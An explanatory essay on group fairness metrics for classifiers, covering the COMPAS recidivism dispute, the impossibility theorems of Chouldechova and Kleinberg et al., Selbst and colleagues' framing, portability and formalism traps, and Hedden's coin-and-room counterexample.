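# Abstraction Traps in Statistical Fairness Metrics: Framing, Portability and Formalism

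## What group fairness metrics measure

Group fairness metrics compare how often an algorithm selects, or makes errors about, members of different social groups. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime, and a loan, a job or release on bail may depend on the prediction. An auditor who suspects that such software disadvantages women can compare its selection or error rates for women and men. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists wanted to know whether aptitude tests were fair to Black students. These comparisons came back into wide use after a 2016 dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

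Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that judging software by group fairness metrics leaves too much out. They criticized abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In their view, fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment, so nobody can assess it by examining the software alone. They call the mistakes that result from this kind of abstraction "abstraction traps". How far their criticism holds depends a good deal on what the metrics measure.

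### Four cells and a base rate

A classifier is a program that sorts people into classes, in the simplest case those it flags and those it does not. Many classifiers first compute a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to have or do the thing predicted, and then flag everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Some people later turn out to have the predicted property and others do not. Each person then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they were flagged and whether they turned out to have the property.

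| | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A "positive" prediction can hurt the person who receives it, as with "likely to reoffend", or help them, as with "likely to repay". This difference often confuses people who compare studies of courts with studies of banks. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property, flagged or not: (TP + FN) divided by the number of people in the group.

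An auditor fills in one such table per group. Two groups give eight counts, and every metric for a yes-or-no flag compares ratios among them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call measures of this sort "oblivious" because they depend only on the prediction, the true outcome and the person's group. They don't use the program's formula or its inputs, so an auditor can compute them even when a company keeps both secret. However, different causes can produce identical counts. *Classification* gives the example of two gaps in acceptance rates, one caused by a spiteful decision maker and the other by a social inequality that arose long before anyone applied.

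### Definitions

Demographic parity holds when the program selects each group at the same rate:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Checking statistical parity doesn't require knowing actual outcomes. A bank can compare approval rates between groups today, but it may have to wait ten years to learn who repays a mortgage. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, link this convenience to the metric's place in many legal and professional frameworks (the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines is a related but looser test).

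Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A firm could satisfy it by selecting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it selected the same percentage of each group. And where base rates differ, a program that predicts every outcome correctly would violate demographic parity, because it would select each group at its own base rate.

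Their alternative looks at errors. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among all those who lack the property:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

In a court, it is how often the score brands as risky a defendant who would not have reoffended. The denominator matters. If one divides the same false positives by everyone the program flagged, the result is a different quantity, the share of flags that are wrong. The false negative rate is the mirror image, FN / (FN + TP), the share of people with the property whom the program missed. Equalized odds holds when both rates are equal across groups:

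FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) are each the same in group A as in group B

Under equalized odds, once we know how a person turned out, their group should make no difference to their chance of being flagged. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion. Hardt and colleagues also argued that it gives companies an incentive to improve their models, because a company whose model works well only for the majority must improve it for everyone else or accept worse performance overall. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires an equal chance of selection across groups only for people with the good outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

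Predictive parity starts from the flag and looks toward the fact. It holds when the same share of flagged people has the property in each group. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

A judge who reads "high risk" on a form can then take it to mean the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. Calibration by group extends the requirement from the flag to every value of the score. People with the same score must have the property equally often, whichever group they belong to:

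P(has the property | score s, group A) = P(has the property | score s, group B), for every s

A stricter version also requires each score to equal the share of people with that score who have the property, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have it. The difference is small, because relabeling the values of a score that passes the looser test makes it pass the stricter one.

A score can be calibrated in both groups without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the only scores above it are 0.6 and 0.9, both calibrated in both groups. If 80% of flagged members score 0.9 in group A and 80% score 0.6 in group B, then 84% of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 66% in group B.

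Models also tend to be calibrated without any deliberate effort to make them fair. *Classification* describes an ordinary model, trained on US census data to predict income with no fairness step, whose scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A company's report that its score is calibrated is therefore little evidence that it took any special care.

### Auditing a system and constraining one

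An auditor who uses a metric collects predictions and outcomes, fills in the tables, and reports the gap without changing the system. Developers also use metrics as constraints. They decide in advance that some gap must stay small and build the model to meet that requirement. Selbst and colleagues describe the usual method, in which researchers fix one definition of fairness as a reusable module and have the training procedure optimize it together with accuracy.

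A developer can impose the constraint before training by reweighting or altering the data. During training, they can penalize the model for the gap between groups, which tends to reduce accuracy the least but requires access to the data and the training code. After training, they can adjust only the model's outputs, typically by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out this last method for equalized odds. It suits a buyer who cannot access the internals of the vendor's model, though critics object that it openly treats people differently by group.

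Fairness constraints can increase the disparities they are meant to reduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one off-the-shelf tool for adjusting cutoffs to models in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The constraint reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5 points, though four cases is a small sample. The five failures among the large gaps all reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the cutoffs on data the model had not seen in training, so part of the problem was measurement.

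### The COMPAS dispute

These metrics became famous through an audit of COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism, or returning to crime. Race is not an input. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that began the dispute, said such scores were increasingly common and informed decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, from setting bond amounts onward.

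*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and ended with 7,214 defendants whom they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest within that time as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as flags.

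The table below gives the results for the two largest groups. The base rates and the shares flagged follow from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
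| Share of flags that were correct (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded from this evidence that the tool was biased against Black defendants. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, the ratio of false positive rates grew to about three to one, so the choice of cutoff did not produce the disparity.

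Northpointe responded by citing the bottom row, which showed that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either group, so the tool met predictive parity. Flores and colleagues separately argued that calibration was the proper test and showed that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova (2017) analyzed the same county's data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and confirmed both sides' descriptions. The score was roughly calibrated, it met predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and at higher ones, and its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs.

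*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset had raised the overall recidivism rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, which don't depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the sample, and ProPublica's main finding largely holds. Predictive values do depend on that proportion, so the 63% and 59% in the table are probably too high.

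The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe with jump-starting the research field. The dispute was hard to settle because both sides could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. ProPublica has a case if two defendants are alike when neither would reoffend, since they should then run the same risk of being falsely flagged. But if defendants are alike when they have the same score, Northpointe has a case, because that score should mean the same thing for both.

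### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

A calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, the classifier catches 60% of the true cases, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the property | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
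| False flags | 200 | 80 |
| People who lack the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The classifier finds the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct, but an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. Group A has more true cases, so the classifier flags more people there. Since the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, group A also has more false flags, and these are spread over fewer innocent people.

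Equalizing the two groups' false positive rates creates another inequality. If group A's rate is lowered to 10% while 60% of its flags stay correct, the classifier can make only 50 false flags and 75 correct ones, so it catches 15% of the true cases in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Raising group B's rate to 40% with the same share of correct flags is impossible, because it would require 320 false flags and 480 correct ones, and group B contains only 200 true cases. If the classifier instead makes 320 false flags and the original 120 correct ones in group B, the error rates match, but only 27% of the flags in group B are correct, compared with 60% in group A.

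Chouldechova gave the general rule. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. A group of N people has (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives and, by the definition of PPV, (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the total number of false positives by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the property gives the formula. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs have to differ. In the example, the first factor is 1 for group A and one quarter for group B, which accounts for the whole fourfold gap.

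For COMPAS, the same formula splits the gap in false positive rates into three factors. Black defendants' false positive rate was about 1.9 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by about 1.6, the larger share of reoffenders correctly flagged among Black defendants multiplies it by about 1.4, and their slightly higher PPV multiplies it by about 0.85. At these base rates, predictive parity made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, but not the particular imbalance that occurred in Broward County.

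Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: (1) the score is calibrated within each group in the strict sense, (2) people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and (3) people who lack the property also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available data determine every person's outcome with certainty.

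A short argument makes this plausible. Let x be the average score of people with the property and y the average score of people without it, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which gives y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

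Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in a situation that nearly fits one of the two exceptions. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a human judge does not avoid the conflict. The exceptions are slightly broader for a yes-or-no flag, because a classifier that never flags anyone falsely can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity even if it misses some true cases.

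Differing base rates also constrain demographic parity, which can then hold together with equalized odds only if the flag carries no information about the outcome. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of its 6,000 older applicants will repay on time, as will a tenth of its 2,000 younger ones. The bank selects 30% of each age group, and within each group it selects 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not. This satisfies both metrics, but it identifies who will repay no better than random selection would.

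*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) generalizes this point by proving that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ at all, some further comparison between them will be unequal, even if the base rates are the same and the model has passed every test on the list. The theorem is strong partly because it defines a violation so broadly. A difference in average age between two groups of borrowers would count, though few people would call that an injustice.

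Selbst and colleagues object to what the counts omit, rather than to the conflicts among them that these theorems address. Three of their five traps apply directly to the metrics. The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair, as when an auditor checks a risk score but ignores whether judges follow it. The portability trap is failing to see that a solution built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The formalism trap is failing to account for the full meaning of fairness, which can depend on procedure and context and be politically contested in ways that no formula can resolve.

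## The argument that fairness cannot be separated from its setting

Computer science students learn the habit of abstraction almost from the start of their training. Selbst and colleagues argue that the researchers who set out to make machine learning fair applied this habit to fairness itself. The researchers defined fairness as a condition on a model's inputs and outputs, then searched for models that met it.

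The argument against separating fairness from its setting starts from the premise that fairness belongs to whole systems, such as criminal justice. A metric computed from a model's predictions describes only one part of such a system, so it can't establish whether the system is fair. On this view, anyone who calls the model fair without mentioning a system makes a category error, which is philosophers' term for ascribing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have, such as weight to the number seven. Narayanan (2025) later restated the claim in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*

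Selbst and colleagues say their 2019 argument echoes Lucy Suchman, Harry Collins, Phil Agre and Diana Forsythe, who told an earlier generation of artificial intelligence researchers that the culture of computer science was defeating the field's own social goals. The five critics were partly criticizing themselves, because two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write technical papers that the article uses as examples. The group also describes most individual work in the field as excellent on its own terms.

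### Three frames and a pretrial hearing

Selbst and colleagues distinguish three "frames", which differ in how much an evaluation takes into account. In the algorithmic frame, a developer has already chosen which data stand for a person and which recorded outcome the model should predict. The evaluation covers only how well the model predicts that outcome, including for people outside its training data. Developers often make those choices by accident, because a certain dataset happened to be available, yet they seldom revisit them. Fairness has no definition in this frame, since the goal is only to match data to outcomes.

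In the data frame, researchers examine the inputs and outputs themselves. They add each person's group membership to the analysis, ask whether the training data reflect past discrimination, and alter the data or the model if so. Group fairness metrics belong to this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

A pretrial hearing shows why the difference matters. The risk score usually estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and sometimes whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. The court decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail, or order detention. In most American jurisdictions the judge receives the score as a recommendation. Some judges may defer to it because a number looks rigorous, some may ignore it, and some may depart from it more readily for one kind of defendant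 than another. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, but that guarantee may no longer hold once judges depart from the thresholds.

Even research that considers the decision tends to simplify it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the fairness literature often reduces a judge's choice to detain or release and a loan officer's to grant or deny, although a judge can also require supervised release and a loan officer also decides the terms of the loan.

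Suppose, for example, that a tool recommends detention for 20% of the defendants in each of two groups, A and B. Judges accept every recommendation to release, but they overrule 10% of the detention recommendations in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends detention | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Judges overrule | 20 | 80 |
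| Court detains | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |

An auditor who examines only the software finds perfect demographic parity, even though the court detains members of group A one and a half times as often as members of group B. Conversely, if the tool recommended detention for 30% of group B and the judges behaved as before, the tool would fail the test but the court would detain 18% of each group. This matters for both common uses of the metrics because, as Fleisher observes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, audits treat a criterion as necessary for fairness and training constraints treat it as sufficient.

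The court's errors depend on which of the tool's recommendations judges overrule, as well as how often. Suppose 80 of the 200 people flagged in group B would have come back to court if released, and judges release 80 of the 200. The detention rate is 12% whichever 80 they release. If they release exactly the 80 who would have come back, nobody in group B is detained by mistake. If they release 80 of the other 120 instead, all 80 mistaken detentions remain.

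*POTs* (2018) describes the same gap in software engineers' terms. A specification sets out what a machine does, and a requirement sets out what should be true in the world. A machine that meets a fairness specification satisfies a fairness requirement only if its surroundings also meet certain conditions. For instance, an algorithm might distribute police officers fairly among neighborhoods, but residents' experience would still depend on what the officers did when they arrived.

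Adding a second piece of software can make outcomes unfair even without a human in between. The textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* warns that a system assembled from fair components may be unfair. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a résumé screen and a personality test, and hires those who pass both. Half of each group passes each test. In group A, the same people pass both tests, so the employer hires 50% of the group. In group B, passing one test is unrelated to passing the other, so the employer hires only 25%.

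These examples show that a fair model doesn't guarantee fair decisions by the people who use it, but they show this with group fairness metrics, computed on detentions and hires instead of predictions. The framing trap is therefore a reason to apply the metrics to those decisions. Selbst and colleagues don't claim that it is a reason to stop measuring, and it isn't one. They want researchers to analyze fairness as a property of the model together with its users.

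### Reusable code and the assumptions inside it

Researchers often leave the judge out because they want their work to be useful outside the courts. Programmers admire code that others can reuse, and Selbst and colleagues describe this preference as close to an aesthetic one, with abstract code seen as more elegant than code tied to one setting. Machine learning suits this preference because it sorts problems by the type of task, so the same classification algorithm can predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or make a bad employee.

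Fairness became another reusable component. In a simplified form, a developer trains the model to minimize

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Nothing in the formula refers to courts or banks. Selbst and colleagues mention one well-regarded method that goes further and wraps around any classifier whatsoever, adjusting its results to meet a chosen definition. Legal rules have traveled in the same way. Watkins and Chen, in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists took a single part of American discrimination law, turned it into a metric and applied it in contexts where it may not belong.

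A portable definition still depends on assumptions about the world. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) made two of them explicit by separating three spaces. The construct space holds what a decision maker would like to know, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space holds what they can measure, such as a score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space holds the results, such as admission or rejection. Nobody can inspect the construct space directly, so anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it.

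One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the qualities that matter. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are about the same in the construct space, so any large gap between their measurements comes from how they were measured.

Suppose a college has 60 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 applicants from group A and 20 from group B score above its cutoff. If the scores accurately reflect ability, the college should admit those 60 people, and admitting 30 from each group would replace ten stronger applicants with ten weaker ones. But if the groups are equally able and the test understates the ability of group B, the college should admit the best 30 from each group, and a single cutoff would reject ten deserving applicants from group B. The scores are the same in both cases, and the single cutoff violates demographic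 parity in both, but it is unjust only in the second.

Friedler and colleagues proved what each assumption provides. They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive decisions that are close. If measuring changes the distance between any two people by at most δ, and the decision procedure changes it by at most δ′, then two people who start within ε of each other end up within ε + δ + δ′. Small errors stay small. This guarantee is worth little if the measurement shifts a whole group, since δ is then large. (A yes-or-no decision can't fully meet this standard anyway, because some nearly identical people will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.)

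Under the equality assumption, groups nearly coincide in the construct space, so a procedure that gives them nearly the same distribution of decisions is guaranteed not to discriminate, as Friedler and colleagues define it. If the groups actually differ, the same procedure discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

More data may not reveal which assumption to adopt. Friedler and colleagues allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ today, for reasons outside their members' control, but that the decision maker should treat them as if they were the same. This reading leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes the assumption a moral choice. Given the same applicants, a college that rewards achievement to date might accept their scores as they stand, while one that wants to offset differences in class background would not.

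The choice also depends on how a setting produces its records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the example of bail, where the court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime while free but can observe only whether the police rearrest them. Where police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, the same conduct leads to more rearrests there. Equalized odds assumes that those records are accurate. That assumption is safer for a bank, which can see every borrower's missed payments, than for a court, so it may no longer hold when a developer moves the metric from lending to bail.

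Computer scientists use domain adaptation and transfer learning to adapt a model to a new setting. These methods represent the new setting as a distribution shift, a change in how often combinations of features and outcomes occur. Selbst and colleagues argue that settings differ in ways that no such shift can express, and that even two courts may differ too much for a tool to transfer well.

Two counties with statistically identical defendants could use the same tool differently. One might send a text message before the hearing to everyone the tool flags, while the other jails them. The false positive rates would be the same, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary text in one county and weeks in jail in the other. A transfer method would have nothing to correct. *Science and Technology Studies* gives a milder example, in which a chatbot trained to give snarky replies may amuse people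 on a gaming platform and offend them on a loan application site.

Selbst and colleagues also draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had considered differences in electrical sockets, but not how villages would share a generator or how people would meter and pay for electricity. The example illustrates well how designers overlook the arrangements their product needs, but it is evidence about fairness metrics only by analogy.

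### Two claims about formulas

The formalism trap combines a modest claim with a much stronger one. The modest claim is that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that some criteria conflict when base rates differ, but their proofs don't determine which criterion a court should give up. To decide, Selbst et al. look at the consequences of each error. When a program screens résumés, a false negative ends the candidate's chances, while a false positive leads to an extra interview for the employer. Judging by these consequences, which the article itself lists, false negatives seem the greater worry, although the article ranks the two errors the other way round. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up, so a court might care most about equalizing false positive rates. A formula could weight each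 error by the harm it does, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The bolder claim is that every mathematical definition of fairness may be inadequate, even one that conflicts with no other definition, because procedure, context and political disagreement are part of the concept.

Procedure matters because the same outcome can be fair or unfair depending on how it came about. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same worker for another reason may not. A table of outcomes would record both dismissals identically. American law on disparate impact treats a gap in selection rates as the start of an inquiry into the employer's reasons. This is a strong objection to metrics that count only outcomes, but a weaker one to formal methods in general, because a rule about a model's inputs is as formal as a rule about error rates. Selbst and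 colleagues themselves cite technical work on choosing inputs so that the procedure is fair.

People draw distinctions all the time, and most are harmless. Selbst and colleagues follow the philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that only cultural context makes some of them wrongful. A teacher might seat pupils by the first letter of their surnames or by race, and it takes some history to explain why the second practice is degrading. The sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that understanding discrimination also requires knowing how a particular society ranks its groups and criticizing that ranking on moral grounds. A fairness metric takes the groups as given, so it would compute the gap between pupils whose surnames begin with A and those whose surnames begin with B in the same way as the gap between Black and white pupils.

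Finally, people disagree about what fairness requires, and legislation, court cases and advocacy change the prevailing answer. Selbst and colleagues object that a programmer who writes one answer into code takes a side without any public process. But statutes also fix definitions, sometimes numerical ones, and legislatures amend them. Because the objection is about who controls the definition and whether anyone can challenge it, much of it would not apply to a formula that a legislature adopted after open debate and could later repeal.

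These arguments establish that common metrics leave out important parts of fairness, but not quite that every possible formula would. A critic could always propose a richer formula, although each addition would need more judgment from someone who knows the setting and would make the formula less portable.

The first of the remaining two traps, the ripple effect trap, is failing to see that a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Selbst and colleagues list seven traditional purposes of punishment, including retribution and rehabilitation, and a risk score used at sentencing serves mainly one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight. The other, the solutionism trap, is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. For example, a court could stop detaining people charged with nonviolent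 offenses. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied all five traps to other branches of AI research, including AI safety.

### Can a part be unfair?

Even if fairness belongs to whole systems, it could also belong to their parts, just as a car and its engine both have mass. The category-error argument therefore fails unless fairness is an emergent property, one that appears only when the parts work together.

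Safety engineers have long treated safety as dependent on its setting. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) contrasts safety with reliability. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to find out how reliably it meets its specification, but statements about the valve's safety are meaningless without information about the plant around it. Leveson adds in the same passage that a component may be perfectly safe in one system and not in another, so a part can still be called safe or unsafe in relation to a particular system.

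*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. It makes sense to call the subsystem unsafe in the MAX-8, whatever its record in the tanker.

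The same analysis applies to fairness. Kroll and colleagues also discuss a well-known health care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. A hospital that uses this model to allocate extra care treats Black patients unfairly, in large part because of the model. An accountant could use the same model to forecast next year's spending without wronging anyone. The model is unfair in a derivative sense, because of how the hospital uses it.

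Selbst and colleagues can accept this on one reading of their text. They first write that fairness is not a property of technical tools, which seems to rule out any talk of unfair models. In the next sentence, they object only to applying the word to technology "separate from a social context". The comparison with safety undermines only the broader claim. Other researchers are less strict. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) holds that social and technical components both take part in discrimination, and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) lists four possible boundaries for an evaluation, from the technical system alone to one that includes users, the organization, and norms and regulations. On that approach, an auditor who examines only the software has chosen one of several possible boundaries and should disclose that choice.

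Safety researchers don't fully agree on how much a component's test results matter for safety. Kroll and colleagues say good scores on fairness benchmarks are necessary for responsible design but not sufficient to establish safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and uses fairness metrics in predictive policing as an example. The invented court fits the second view better, because it could detain both groups equally even if its tool failed demographic parity.

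That court also shows a limit of the comparison with safety. An engineer who knows that pilots react late can make a warning sound earlier without anyone objecting. The equivalent change in the court would be to recommend detention for 30% of group B, so that lenient judges end up detaining 18%. Detention rates would then be equal, but only because the tool had recommended detention for 100 more people because of their group, and few would call that tool fairer. Deciding which part of a system is unfair requires judging who is responsible for what, which can't be done just by calculating each part's effect on the outcome.

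Lazar and Stone (2023) offer a more direct challenge in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, arguing that a model can be unjust in itself, apart from any decision that people make with it. They hold that a model is just only if developers could not improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They mention exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras treat lighter skin as normal. If that is unjust even before anyone acts on an alert, then fairness also applies to systems that don't make decisions.

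They also have practical reasons for judging predictions separately. If a prediction counts as good only because of the decisions it leads to, an official who cites it to justify one of those decisions is reasoning in a circle. And engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the people with the authority to decide.

Lazar and Stone judge a model separately from the decisions later made with it, but still within its social setting. Their principle applies only where some groups are systematically disadvantaged, and they consider an unjust model worse when a powerful organization endorses it. Their view therefore contradicts the claim that tools are never unfair and supports the claim that judging a tool requires knowing its setting. Their theory, predictive justice, may not cover every case. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-tracking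 algorithms that both distribute harm unevenly under unjust conditions yet seem morally different, and finds that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, can fully explain why.

The category-error argument may also rule out more than it should. A court is itself part of a larger system that includes police, prosecutors, legislatures and an economy that leaves some people unable to afford bail. If parts of a system can't be fair or unfair, neither can courts. Selbst and colleagues avoid this result in practice. They concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. That is still an abstraction, so they are in effect asking for a boundary that includes whatever would change the judgment about fairness, and what would change it is partly a matter of fact.

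### Which claims evidence can test

Whether fairness makes sense without a setting, and whether a theorem can rank the values it shows to be in conflict, are conceptual questions. No study of courts could show that the answer to either is yes, so they have to be judged by argument and well-chosen examples. The invented court is one such example, and it proves that a tool with equal rates can be used in a court whose own rates are unequal. It doesn't show that any real judge overrules 10% of recommendations for one group and 40% for another.

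Whether the tool's demographic parity extends to actual detentions depends on how judges behave, which is an empirical question. If they overruled a quarter of the detention recommendations in both groups, the court would detain 15% of each, preserving parity. The framing trap would then do little harm there, at least by that metric.

Selbst and colleagues make the similarly testable claim that a portable approach will "almost always" undo the fairness people wanted. Neither one counterexample nor a few striking failures would settle this, so a good test would follow many models from one place to another and count how often their fairness properties held. They also predict that labeling code "fair" will lead other developers to reuse it carelessly, which researchers could check by watching developers work.

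The formalism trap is harder to test. Researchers can ask people whether they care about procedure when outcomes are equal, and whether their views differ between hiring and bail. If people cared only about outcomes, that would cast doubt on the claim that procedure is a core part of the ordinary concept of fairness. But a survey can't show that the majority is right, and Selbst and colleagues would be unlikely to let majority opinion settle what counts as discrimination. In 2019 they cited studies of courts to show that judges use risk scores inconsistently. For most of their other empirical claims, they relied on reasoning and on cases from the history of technology.

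## Counterexamples to equal rates as a test of fairness

The stronger of the two claims in the formalism trap is that every mathematical definition of fairness may be inadequate. Philosophers have tested this claim by looking for counterexamples to one metric at a time. A metric is necessary for fairness if every fair algorithm satisfies it, and sufficient if every algorithm that satisfies it is fair. A definition of fairness must be both. One fair algorithm with unequal rates therefore shows that equal rates are not necessary, and one unfair algorithm with equal rates shows that they are not sufficient. The cases can be artificial, provided readers agree about what is fair in them.

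### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagined a population in which each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

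The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair to everyone.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads in room A, and 6 and 4 of the two groups of 10 get heads in room B. The base rate of heads is 10 out of 20 in both rooms, but the rooms differ in their labels, the number of people with each label, and the number of heads in each group.

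| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that were correct (PPV) | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that were correct | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

This arrangement violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden lists from the literature, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The exception is calibration by group, which no arrangement of the coins could violate, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

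These gaps arise because most of room A's coins are far from 0.5 and all of room B's are close to it, which makes room B harder to predict. The conflict theorems from the COMPAS dispute can't explain the gaps, since they apply only when base rates differ. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including the clear cases, so it can differ between groups even when the algorithm treats borderline cases identically. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Lowering room B's false positive rate to 3/10 would mean predicting tails for a quarter of the people with 0.6 coins, and each of those predictions would be more likely wrong than right.

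Hedden adds that the example doesn't depend on coins. If borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults can violate the same ten criteria, depending on who ends up in which room. Past injustice may have shaped the borrowers' records, but the algorithm still doesn't wrong anyone because of their room.

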